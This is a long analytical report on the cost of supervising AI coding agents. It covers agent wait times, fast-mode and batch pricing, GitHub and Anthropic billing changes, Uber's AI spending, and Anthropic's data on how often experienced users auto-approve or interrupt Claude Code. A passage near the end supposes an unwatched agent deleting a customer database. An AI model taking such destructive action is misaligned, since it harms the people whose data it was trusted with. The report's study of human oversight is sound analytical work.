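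A newer study, *TraceLab* (2026), measured how long coding agents take to respond. The median request took 38 seconds, but the mean was 4.3 minutes because a few requests took very long. One in ten lasted more than 6.4 minutes, and one in a hundred more than 43.9 minutes. These times roughly fit the range the interviewee expected, from five seconds to an hour.

With a distribution like this, the longer a request has already run, the longer it is likely to continue. When a request begins, it has a 1% chance of running past 44 minutes. Once it has run for 6.4 minutes, that chance is 10%. A reasonable habit would be to stay for the first minute, since more than half of requests finish by then, and to leave if the agent is still working.

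Even a model that generated text instantly would shorten these waits by less than half, because tools, such as test suites and other commands, accounted for about 60% of the response time in *TraceLab*. Text generation accounted for about 41%, with a small overlap.

The agent was working for about 36% of session time, with breaks between requests capped at one hour. This figure includes all the time the agent ran, whether or not anyone waited for it. METR's 4% comes from recordings of what people were doing at their screens, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that waiting has increased ninefold.

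METR has not produced a comparable number in its follow-up. In a February 2026 statement, reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR called its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. Such a developer may be reviewing one agent's work while two others run, and it is unclear whether she is waiting.

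## Anthropic's fast mode and the price of a shorter wait

Developers who wait for an agent can pay to wait less. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling its Opus model at two speeds. Typing "/fast" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, makes the model write up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, at a higher price per token. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model's abilities stay the same because only the way the company runs it differs.

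### Why speed costs more to serve

Reading the model's weights from memory for each token takes a chip as long for one user as for hundreds, so providers serve many users in one batch, and each pass through the model adds one token to every user's answer. The chip also has to read each user's context, meaning the conversation and files so far, and users can't share that work. In Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from April 2026, the chip designer Reiner Pope models both reading times. If one leaves out the time for arithmetic, a pass takes

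t = M + u·b

where M is the time to read the model, u is the time to read one user's context, and b is the number of users in the batch. Each user receives 1/t tokens a second. The chip produces b/t tokens a second in total, so the cost of a token is proportional to t/b.

Suppose M is 10 milliseconds and u is 0.02 milliseconds.

| Users in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Relative cost per token |
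|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 28 ms | 36 | 32,100 | 1 |
| 60 | 11.2 ms | 89 | 5,360 | 6 |
| 1 | 10.02 ms | 100 | 100 | 322 |

These numbers are invented to reproduce fast mode's launch terms of 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. They also show why nobody sells much more speed this way. Giving one user the whole chip adds only 12% to the speed of the 60-user batch and makes each token more than 50 times as expensive. Pope says serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

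Small batches are faster because each pass has less to read. The wait for a batch to fill hardly matters, since in Pope's account a new one starts about every 20 milliseconds whether or not it is full. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, the software engineer Goedecke first compared batching to a bus that leaves when enough passengers have boarded, then added a correction.

The speed gained from smaller batches depends on long contexts. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that on a single chip with short contexts, shrinking the batch below a certain size raises the cost without increasing speed. Coding agents usually have long contexts, so they should benefit more.

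A provider can also spread the model over more chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips must exchange results at every layer of the model, which takes longer as more chips are added. Erdil therefore finds that speed peaks at a certain number of chips, even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the fastest setup uses 48 Nvidia H100 chips and gives one user 122 tokens a second. A setup that balances speed against cost uses eight chips to serve 58 users at 61 tokens a second each.

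Anthropic hasn't disclosed which method it uses. Goedecke is fairly confident that fast mode means smaller batches, but one of his readers suggested heavier use of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. By Erdil's formula, if the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, drafting four tokens yields about three per pass and drafting eight yields about 4.2. Doubling the number of drafted tokens increases output per pass by about 40%, but more of the large model's checking is wasted. Either method would explain why faster tokens cost more.

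### From six times the price to twice

The table gives Anthropic's prices in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Model | Listed by | Standard | Fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 |

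Willison (2026) noted in *Claude*, a launch-day blog post, that fast mode was half price until February 16, so the first users paid three times the standard rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists higher prices for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, at $60 per million input tokens and $225 per million output tokens. Anthropic has since dropped that surcharge.

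The large cut in fast mode prices came on May 28. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode* reports that Opus 4.7 still cost $30 and $150 in fast mode. Anthropic's *Pricing* confirms both rates for Opus 5.5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms both for that newer, more capable model. Fable's predecessor had no listed fast rate, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

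The advertised speedup stayed at 2.5 times throughout. If prices followed costs on the same hardware, the February ratio would imply a batch one-fifteenth the size of the standard one, and the current ratio would imply a batch one-fifth the size. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run fast mode or accepted a lower margin, but the prices alone don't show which.

Opus 5.5 in fast mode now costs the same per token as Fable 5.2 at standard speed, so a developer can choose a quicker model or a better one at that price. But the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge, Franzen reports that Fable averaged $6.72 a task at its "high" effort setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for a nearly identical score. Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much work the model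 puts into a task, also shortens the wait and saves money, but it may produce worse work.

### Discounts for work that can wait

The same companies also charge less for work that can wait.

| Company | Service | Price compared with standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Batch | 50% less | Results come later |
| OpenAI | Batch and Flex | 50% less | Slower; Flex is sometimes unavailable |
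| OpenAI | Background requests | 30% or 40% less | Within two or eight hours |
| Google | Batch | 50% less | Up to 24 hours |
| Google | Flex | 50% less | Target of 1 to 15 minutes |
| Google | Priority | 75–100% more | Seconds |
| OpenAI | Fast mode | 100% more | Faster than standard |
| Anthropic | Fast mode | 100% more | Up to 2.5 times the output speed |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's half-price and double-price rates. The discounts for background requests apply to GPT-6.2 Astra and three other models, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

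Larger batches alone can't explain discounts of 50%, because, as Pope points out, each user's context still has to be read however many users share the model. In the example above, even an infinitely large batch would cut the cost by only 36%. The rest of the discount probably comes from using chips that would otherwise stand idle. Google's documentation says that Flex runs on off-peak, "sheddable" capacity, which Google can take back when other customers need it. OpenAI's *Flex processing* says that a request may fail for lack of resources, in which case the customer pays nothing.

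These discounts suit agents less well than bulk work. A company can submit 10,000 documents for translation in one batch, but an agent must see the result of one step before it can take the next. Google aims to answer Flex requests in one to 15 minutes. At that rate, a run of 50 steps would take between 50 minutes and twelve and a half hours. Batch, which can take up to 24 hours a step, would be too slow for such a run. Anthropic lets customers of Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents, pay extra for speed, but it excludes the service from the batch discount because it regards the sessions as "stateful and interactive".

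Still, the price lists roughly divide work by whether someone is waiting for it. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid iteration, live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and automated pipelines. OpenAI suggests Flex for model evaluations and other asynchronous work.

However, people waiting for an answer aren't necessarily supervising the AI. Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* recommends the higher-priced Priority tier for customer support bots and live content moderation. A customer waiting for a support bot has no duty to check its work. The higher price shows that somebody needs the output soon, but it is only weak evidence that anybody will examine it.

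The gap between what the most and least patient customers pay has also narrowed. An earlier rate card, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, lists output at $12.50 per million tokens in batch and $150 in fast mode, or 12 times as much. For Opus 5.5, fast mode costs four times as much as batch.

### Paying to stay with a ten-minute run

Suppose the developer from the base example has a ten-minute task that uses $3 of tokens at standard speed. As before, her time is worth $1.50 a minute and leaving costs $9.50 before tokens. In fast mode, the run takes four minutes if all of it speeds up.

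| Choice | Tokens | Time and expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, standard speed | $3 | $9.50 | $12.50 |
| Watch, standard speed | $3 | $15 | $18 |
| Watch, fast mode at twice the price | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| Watch, fast mode at six times the price | $18 | $6 | $24 |
| Watch, fast mode at twice the price, half the run spent on tools | $6 | $10.50 | $16.50 |

In February, she would have done better to leave, or even to watch at standard speed, than to watch in fast mode. At the current price, watching in fast mode is her best option by 50 cents. If tokens cost 30 cents for each minute of standard-speed work, fast mode raises the longest run worth watching from 6.3 minutes to 10.6. At six times the standard price, the limit would have been 4.5 minutes.

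The last row is more realistic, because fast mode doesn't speed up tools. If tools take up half the run, she should again leave rather than watch. Watching is the better choice in this example only if text generation takes up at least 94% of the run. If it took up 41%, as in *TraceLab*, a ten-minute run would still last about seven and a half minutes in fast mode.

Fast mode generates tokens faster, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the first one will arrive sooner. If an agent makes 50 separate requests and waits two seconds for each answer to begin, it still spends 100 seconds waiting.

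A developer who has already decided to watch pays $3 extra to save six minutes if the whole run speeds up, or 50 cents a minute. If half the run is spent on tools, she pays $1 a minute, and with *TraceLab*'s proportions she pays about $1.22. All three rates are below the $1.50 that a minute of her time is worth. At six times the standard price, she would have paid $2.50 a minute even if the whole run sped up.

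Erdil estimates the value of speed differently. He assumes that a token's value to a customer grows as a power of its speed, and finds that a power of about three fits the speeds at which companies served open models in 2024. By that rule, tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast are worth almost 16 times as much, so the February price was a bargain. But the power varies between customers, and it is close to zero for a developer who has gone to lunch, since she would be no better off if the agent finished in four minutes instead of ten.

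If she leaves and the result can wait, a half-price service such as Flex would reduce her total from $12.50 to $11, which is less than the total for watching in fast mode. Paying for fast mode while she is away makes sense only when the delay is expensive, for instance when a shop can't take orders until the agent finishes.

The example also assumes that she catches errors equally well at both speeds. Goedecke puts Opus 4.6 at about 65 tokens a second normally and 170 in fast mode, or roughly 12 and 32 times the speed at which people read. If the extra speed lowers her chance of catching an error from 50% to below about 38%, the 50-cent advantage disappears. No published test has measured whether faster output makes people miss more errors.

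### The rules around the switch

Fast mode is less attractive to subscribers than the worked example suggests. Claude Code subscribers pay for it with usage credits, a separate balance for use beyond the plan, even when they have some of their plan's allowance left. At standard speed, the allowance would have covered the tokens. For a subscriber in the worked example, watching in fast mode therefore costs $12 and leaving costs $9.50, so leaving is the better choice.

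Turning on fast mode halfway through a session costs extra. At standard speed, Anthropic temporarily caches the context and charges much less to read it again. Fast mode has a separate cache, so a user who turns it on for the first time in a conversation pays the full fast rate for the entire context. On Opus 5.5, a context of 200,000 tokens costs $1.60 at that rate, compared with four cents to read it from the standard cache. The difference more than wipes out the 50-cent advantage. Each later switch, in either direction, requires rereading part or all of the context at the uncached price. Anthropic advises users to turn fast mode on at the start of a session, when they can't yet know which parts will be slow.

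A user who loses patience during a run can't speed it up, because if she types the fast mode command while the agent works, the new speed applies only from the next turn. Fast mode also has its own usage limits. When she reaches them, Claude Code returns to standard speed and price until they reset, so a run she expected to finish in four minutes may take much longer.

Caching can also make it more expensive to leave an agent waiting. Customers who use Anthropic's models directly can pay to keep a context in the cache for five minutes or an hour. If an agent on the five-minute setting stops at a permission prompt and nobody answers for ten minutes, storing a 200,000-token context again on Opus 5.5 costs $1, compared with four cents if someone had answered before the cache expired. Managed Agents sessions cost eight cents an hour to run, but this charge stops while they wait for the user.

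For companies on the Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode is off until an account owner enables it. Once someone turns it on, it normally stays on in later sessions. Anthropic lets companies make every session start at standard speed instead, and recommends this to control costs when people run several sessions at once. A developer with four agents can follow at most one closely, yet without that setting she might pay double for all four. Fast mode also works in cloud sessions, which can run with nobody at the screen.

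Anthropic's documentation gives no figures on how many people use fast mode or what they use it for. Subscribers can see how much they spent on usage credits, but not how much of that went to fast mode. Companies that pay by the token can separate their spending by speed, so they could check whether their developers mostly use fast mode for short exchanges or leave it on for long runs.

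## The 2026 billing changes at GitHub and Anthropic

In 2026 GitHub and Anthropic set out to change what they charge for, which can affect whether an agent is worth watching even when its model and speed stay the same. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot that includes several agents. Until June 2026 it charged for Copilot mostly by the number of instructions a user sent, and it now charges most users by the token. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers by the token when they ran Claude from scripts, but suspended the plan on the day it was due to start.

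### Paying for each instruction

GitHub began billing for "premium requests" in June 2025. The $10-a-month Pro plan included 300 a month, the $39 Pro+ plan included 1,500, and extra requests cost four cents each. GitHub counted only the prompts a user sent to an agent, not the agent's own steps, such as reading files and running commands. Follow-up prompts counted in full, so a developer who asked for a plan and then replied to it used two requests. Each model also had a multiplier. A prompt to a model with a multiplier of three used three requests, while prompts to the basic models included in a plan used none.

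In July 2025 GitHub (2025) priced its background agent at one request per session, however many files the agent changed. It told customers they could now delegate up to 20 times as many tasks within their allowance and "focus on something else" while the agent worked. Under later rules, GitHub charged another request for each comment a user sent to steer a running session.

A correction therefore cost as much as a new task, though reading along was free. The cheapest way to use the agent was to write one long instruction that covered everything, leave, and come back when it had finished.

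At $1.50 a minute, though, four cents buys less than two seconds of the developer's time, so the price of an extra request can hardly have stopped her from correcting a mistake. The monthly allowance was probably a stronger deterrent. Three hundred requests come to about 14 per working day, and with a multiplier of ten they cover only 30 prompts a month. A developer close to her limit had good reason to save her corrections for one long message. Long sessions also added some cost, because the background agent ran on GitHub Actions, which rents out machines by the minute.

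GitHub dropped the system because of its own costs. In its announcement, GitHub said that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost a user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. It called this "no longer sustainable".

### Credits, pools and caps

Since June 1, 2026, Copilot has charged in AI Credits worth one cent each. GitHub counts input, output and cached tokens and converts them into credits at each model's published rates. At first, every paid plan included credits equal to its price, from $10 for Pro to $39 for Pro+ and for each Enterprise seat. Annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers could stay on premium requests until their plans expired, but with higher multipliers.

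GitHub has since become more generous to individuals. Its *Usage-based billing for individuals* lists $15 of credits for the $10 plan, $70 for the $39 plan and $200 for a new $100 plan. GitHub can change the amount of credit above the subscription price as the economics of AI change. Companies received extra credits only for the first three months. According to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026), the allowance then fell from $30 to $19 for each Business seat and from $70 to $39 for each Enterprise seat.

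A company's credits go into a shared pool. Ten Business seats contribute $190 a month, and one developer with a long-running agent can use up much of it. GitHub's *Managing AI credits* warns administrators that one user's use affects how much is left for everyone else. Managers can also look up how much each person has used and on which model.

GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes two kinds of spending limit. A limit on an individual covers everything that person uses and always stops her when she reaches it. A budget for a team or a whole company starts to count only when the pool is empty, and charges continue past it unless an administrator has turned on a separate setting to stop them.

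A developer who ran out of premium requests could carry on with a basic model, but one who runs out of credits has to wait for the next billing cycle or for an administrator to raise her limit. If she runs out after an agent has finished a large change, she can't use Copilot to explain, repair or review it.

Such limits are hard to plan around because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a task will take. In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), the analyst Rob Sanfilippo makes this point about credits in general and advises customers to monitor their costs closely.

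### One task under both systems

Suppose a developer gives Copilot a task that takes 40 steps on Claude Opus 5.5, where a step is one call to the model. The context starts at 40,000 tokens, and each step adds 3,000, of which the model writes 1,000. The model rereads the whole context at every step, which adds up to almost 3.8 million reread tokens over the run.

GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Opus 5.5 at $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, $5 per million added to the cache and $20 per million of output. At those rates, the run costs 76 cents for re-reading, 78 cents for adding new text to the cache and 80 cents for output, or $2.34 in all. Without a cache, the re-reading alone would cost about $15.

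The table compares this with premium requests at four cents each, for a model with a multiplier of one. It leaves out machine time. In the rows with corrections, the developer sends a short message after steps 10, 20 and 30, and the agent still needs 40 steps.

| What the developer does | Premium requests | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the agent alone, and it succeeds | $0.04 | $2.34 |
| Corrects it three times, promptly | $0.16 | $2.34 |
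| Corrects it three times, each time after the cache has expired | $0.16 | $3.74 |
| Lets a bad run finish, then starts again | $0.08 | $4.68 |
| Stops a bad run after 10 steps, then starts again | $0.08 | $2.97 |

Three corrections quadrupled the price under premium requests. Under credits, corrections sent promptly cost almost nothing apart from any extra work they cause. An extra step late in the run costs six to seven cents, so three corrections that each add five steps would cost about $1.

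Slow corrections cost more because the cache expires, as it does when permission prompts go unanswered. Reloading a total of 291,000 tokens adds $1.40 here. A developer can avoid this charge by following the run closely or by leaving and answering notifications quickly.

The largest change is in what a developer saves by stopping a bad run early. Under premium requests, she saved time but no request charges, because GitHub paid for the wasted tokens. Under credits, stopping after ten steps saves her $1.71.

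Credits give people little reason to split work into smaller tasks, which are easier to check. Splitting a 40-step run into two 20-step runs, each starting from 40,000 tokens, would save only six cents.

For someone on a small plan, the total matters more than the price of any one correction. In May, the Pro plan's 300 requests could have covered 300 40-step runs like this one on a model with a multiplier of one. The $10 of credits that replaced them covered four, and today's $15 covers six. A typical chat exchange is still cheap. The Indiana Office of Technology puts one at 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, which cost about three cents on Opus 5.5. The 40-step run costs roughly 84 times as much, though the two cost the same under premium requests.

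### Anthropic's plan for scripted use

Claude subscribers can type instructions to Claude Code, run it from a script with the command "claude -p", or build their own agents with a toolkit called the Agent SDK. All three count toward their plan's usage limits.

On May 13, 2026, Anthropic announced that scripted use would stop counting toward those limits on June 15 and would instead draw on a separate monthly credit. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* lists the credit as $20 for Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for the two levels of Max, the more expensive plan. Anthropic would deduct scripted use from the credit at full API rates, the per-token prices that software companies pay. Subscribers who ran out could pay for more at the same rates or wait for the next month's credit.

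That would have been a steep price rise for heavy users. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that subscriptions had given people 15 to 30 times as much agent use as the same money would buy at API rates. On that estimate, a $100 subscriber who used Claude only through scripts would have had their monthly usage cut from at least $1,500 to $100. Zed had a reason to stress the cost because its users stood to lose from the change, but other evidence also points to a large subsidy. Willison (2026), in *3rd June 2026*, estimated that he used about $1,000 a month each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on plans that cost him $100 each.

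Anthropic softened the announcement by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from the same day, an increase it later extended to August 19.

The split never took effect because Anthropic paused it on June 15. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, updated October 7, says that scripts still count toward the subscription's limits when the user is signed in with their plan.

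In October Anthropic did introduce monthly credits, but as an addition to its Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for Max subscribers and up to $500 in a shared balance for small companies on the Team plan. Subscribers can spend these credits on scripts and their own applications, but not on interactive Claude Code. Pro subscribers, who would have received $20 under the May plan, get no credits.

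Many large companies would have noticed little difference anyway. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* listed an Enterprise seat in August at $20 a month plus all usage at API rates, so companies with those seats already paid for each token, whether or not their developers were at the screen.

### What "interactive" meant

Anthropic's plan sorted usage into two categories by the program that sent the request. A person could be present or absent in either category, so the plan did not charge specifically for leaving agents unsupervised. Prove AI, a software vendor, nevertheless described the categories as people prompting models directly and systems working "without a human in the loop".

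| Use of Claude | Is anyone watching? | Billing under the May plan |
|---|---|---|
| Typing to Claude Code in a terminal and reading along | Yes | Subscription limits |
| Starting Claude Code in a terminal with auto-approve on, then going to lunch | No | Subscription limits |
| Typing to Claude Code through Zed's editor and reading along | Yes | Separate credit |
| Running a script overnight | No | Separate credit |

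In Zed's case, Anthropic's definition of scripted use had little to do with whether a developer was watching the agent. Zed connects to agents through an open protocol, and Anthropic counted anything that arrived that way as scripted use. Zed therefore advised its users to run Anthropic's own program in a terminal inside the editor, which would keep them on their subscription limits. A developer who did this would be using the same model on the same code, in the same window. If she found changes easier to inspect in the editor itself than in the terminal, she would have paid more under Anthropic's plan to work that way.

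Anthropic had a commercial reason for drawing the line there, since heavy use through third-party tools had strained its flat-rate pricing, according to The Decoder. A company can also identify the program that sends a request far more easily than it can tell whether anyone is reading the output. Any discount for supervised work would be hard to enforce for the same reason, because a user could claim it by leaving a window open.

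### Whether a meter makes people watch

Charging by the token might improve supervision because people who track their spending will also watch the agents that use the tokens. But tokens may cost so little compared with wages that charging for them has little effect.

The second view fits the arithmetic better, at least for a single run. In the worked example, stopping a bad run early saves $1.71, which is worth 68 seconds of the developer's time. She saves that money only when the agent goes wrong and she notices, which happens in one run out of ten with the base example's odds, so the expected saving is 17 cents. GitHub's change therefore lengthens the longest run worth watching by about seven seconds. Ten minutes of watching costs $15, so saved tokens alone would pay for it only if a bad run wasted $150 of them.

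This changes when the developer can't buy more credits. Suppose her company limits her to the $19 of credits that come with her seat. That covers eight runs a month, so a wasted run uses up an eighth of her monthly allowance. She might well watch a run to protect it, even though its tokens cost less than she earns in two minutes. A freelancer on the $10 plan who won't pay for extra credits is in a similar position. The case that metering encourages supervision is strongest for developers like these.

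Uber is the best-documented example of a company with the opposite problem. Its engineers were already using metered tools, but early in 2026 it rewarded heavier use by ranking teams on an internal leaderboard according to how much they used AI tools. It spent its AI coding budget for the year in four months. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber's operating chief could not yet connect the usage to more useful features for customers.

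Uber then limited each person's spending to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. Quartz also reported that staff can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for exceptions.

These sums are no longer trivial compared with wages. Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package for its software engineers in the United States. Probably few engineers spend that much. Orosa, in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, puts heavy users at about $2,000 a month and the number of engineers with Claude Code at roughly 5,000. If all 5,000 reached the limit on one tool, the bill would be $90 million a year, under 3% of what Uber spent on research and development in 2025. One bad run adds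 only $2 to that bill, so an engineer may not notice the expense even though the finance department will certainly notice the total.

Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that by August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. The cost of a session was 52% below its June peak. Even with the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen by about 34% since April, so switching to cheaper models can't fully explain the savings.

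Most of the measures Uber described work without anybody watching an agent. Software now sends each task to a suitable model, the default settings are cheaper, and Uber makes better use of caching. According to Fortune (2026), the company's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said Uber also shows engineers their usage and their cost per hour. This measure is the most likely to make people pay attention to a running agent, but Uber introduced it along with the others, and the published figures don't separate its effect. Sessions could have become cheaper because engineers stopped bad runs sooner, or because of the caching and the new defaults.

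By then, Uber's engineers, about 5,000 of them, ran more than 30,000 agent tasks a day, or about six each. That is few enough that they could have watched many of their tasks, though the reports don't cover whether they did.

At GitHub, heavy use continued after the change. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the credits spent on agentic features had more than doubled since token billing began. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in late October that agents were submitting six times as many pull requests as six months earlier. So token billing did not drive developers away from agents in large numbers. These figures don't rule out slower growth, though, because there were no credits before June to compare with, and companies had extra ones to spend until the end of August.

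Neither figure measures supervision. A developer who sends twice as many tasks might watch all of them or none. GitHub could learn more by counting how often developers corrected an agent or stopped it early, and comparing annual subscribers who stayed on premium requests with monthly subscribers who moved to credits. The comparison would be imperfect because GitHub raised the multipliers for annual subscribers on the same day, but it would reflect supervision much better than total spending does.

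Spending limits may even give people a reason to watch less. If a developer's personal limit is $50, an agent that gets stuck in a loop overnight can't waste more than that, so she can leave it running with less worry. In the break-even model, the limit reduces L, the loss that early detection would avoid, but only the part that comes from wasted tokens. It doesn't prevent other damage, such as the deletion of a customer database, which an agent can do with a few cents' worth of tokens.

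### When checking also costs tokens

Metering applies to AI that checks code as well as AI that writes it. In early 2026, having Copilot review a pull request and comment on possible errors used one premium request, according to a course on FAUN.dev. Since June 1, each review has used 13 for annual subscribers who kept the old system. At four cents a request, the price of a review rose from 4 to 52 cents. A Pro subscriber on that system can now get 23 reviews from her monthly allowance if she uses it for nothing else.

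Customers on credits pay according to how thorough the review is. GitHub estimates an average of 25 cents for the lightest level, $1.50 for the middle one and $10 for the most thorough, plus machine time. Large changes cost more, and a single review at the top level can reach $25. GitHub picks the model without disclosing which one, so a customer can't work out the price beforehand.

For the 40-step task above, a mid-level review would raise the bill from $2.34 to $3.84, and the most thorough one would raise it to $12.34. When the background agent wrote the code, GitHub charges the review first to the person who worked with the agent on the change. If that person has a spending limit, each review leaves less for their next task, and they can save credits by skipping reviews. Anthropic's split would have created a similar problem for reviews that run automatically through Claude Code's GitHub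 Actions, which Anthropic classed as scripted use.

Skipping the review often costs more than it saves. If an undetected error costs $20, as in the base example, a $1.50 review pays for itself when it has at least a 7.5% chance of finding one that nobody else would have caught. A $10 review would need a 50% chance, so it makes sense mainly for changes that could do more damage. Ten minutes of a colleague's time costs $15, more than either review, but doesn't appear on the Copilot bill. A manager who looks only at that bill could cut AI reviews and believe she had saved money, even if her developers then spent longer checking the code or stopped checking it.

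## How Claude Code users change their supervision with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code using the agent's logs, which, unlike billing records, can show whether people stop it partway through its work. Experienced users more often let the agent run without permission prompts, but they also interrupt it more often.

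### What Anthropic measured

The study covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. To compare people by experience, Anthropic counted the sessions on each account opened after September 19, 2025. The rates in the table come from logged behavior. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they relied on Claude's classifications for anything that required reading them, such as why a user had interrupted.

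| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop one midway, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from looser rules, so its interpretation deserves a closer look.

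Part of the rise in auto-approve may only reflect people changing a setting they disliked. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most plans now start in auto mode, where a second model approves or blocks each risky action. The 20% figure therefore no longer describes a new user.

### Most turns are too short to leave

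The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. That is far below the base example's break-even of about six minutes, so developers at any experience level have good reason to stay at their desks for most turns. Auto-approve therefore mainly saves them some clicking.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. A developer who sends 50 prompts each working day would get a turn that long about once a month.

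This growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them. But people may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth curve. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If these changes can lower the figure within weeks, similar changes may have contributed to the earlier growth.

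Independent data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had chosen to record their agents. In the Claude Code sessions, which run to September 2026, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The exact figures may not hold for other users, because these developers were early adopters of a new logging tool and the toolmaker's own project supplied about 16% of all sessions.

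### Whether individual users change

The experience curves compare accounts at different stages, and many people who try a tool don't stay with it. Someone who joined on September 19 needed an average of about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out. People who use an agent that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start.

Both of Anthropic's curves could appear even if no user ever changed their habits. Suppose that 80% of newcomers are light users, who auto-approve 15% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of turns, and the other 20% are heavy users, who auto-approve 42% and interrupt 9%. Newcomers as a whole then auto-approve about 20% of sessions and interrupt 5% of turns. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the figures at that point are 42% and 9%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts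 from their first sessions to their 750th, and its post doesn't report that comparison.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because each of their turns contains more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April, found that a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If users are equally likely to interrupt at every action, and they interrupt 5% of five-action turns, they would interrupt almost 12% of 12-action turns, which is more than enough to explain a rise to 9%.

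But "expert" in that report means someone who knows the subject of the task, as judged by Claude from the transcript, so a person who has used Claude Code 700 times can still be a novice on a tax law task. Experts also bring different work. Among sessions of similar kind and value, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more in total. By the same arithmetic, turns 41% longer would raise the interruption rate from 5% to 7%, half of the increase.

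Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that harder tasks could explain some of the rest. People interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks, and experienced users may take on more of them. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, however, the share of tool calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

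A rough calculation also tests Anthropic's own explanation. The calculation assumes that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve actions by hand and at another when auto-approve is on, and that experience changes only how often they turn it on. Raising auto-approve use from 20% to 40% of sessions would then lift the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% with auto-approve on. The 21% rate seems far too high. The users studied by Baumann and colleagues interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, and the rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on whether the agent had written all, some or none of the committed code.

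Some users therefore probably do change how they supervise, but probably not enough to explain the whole rise. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing interruption rates separately for sessions with and without auto-approve.

Developers in the public projects also handed over more work without interrupting the agent more often. Between February and recent months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, while interruption rates stayed roughly level. But new developers kept joining, so Baumann and colleagues were not following a fixed group as it gained experience.

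### What an interruption can show

An interruption shows that someone was there and chose to act, which is more than a long string of approvals shows, but it doesn't show how many errors the person missed. If people interrupt only when they catch a real error, the interruption rate is p·d, where p is the chance that the agent makes an error and d is the chance that the user catches it. Very different users can therefore have the same rate.

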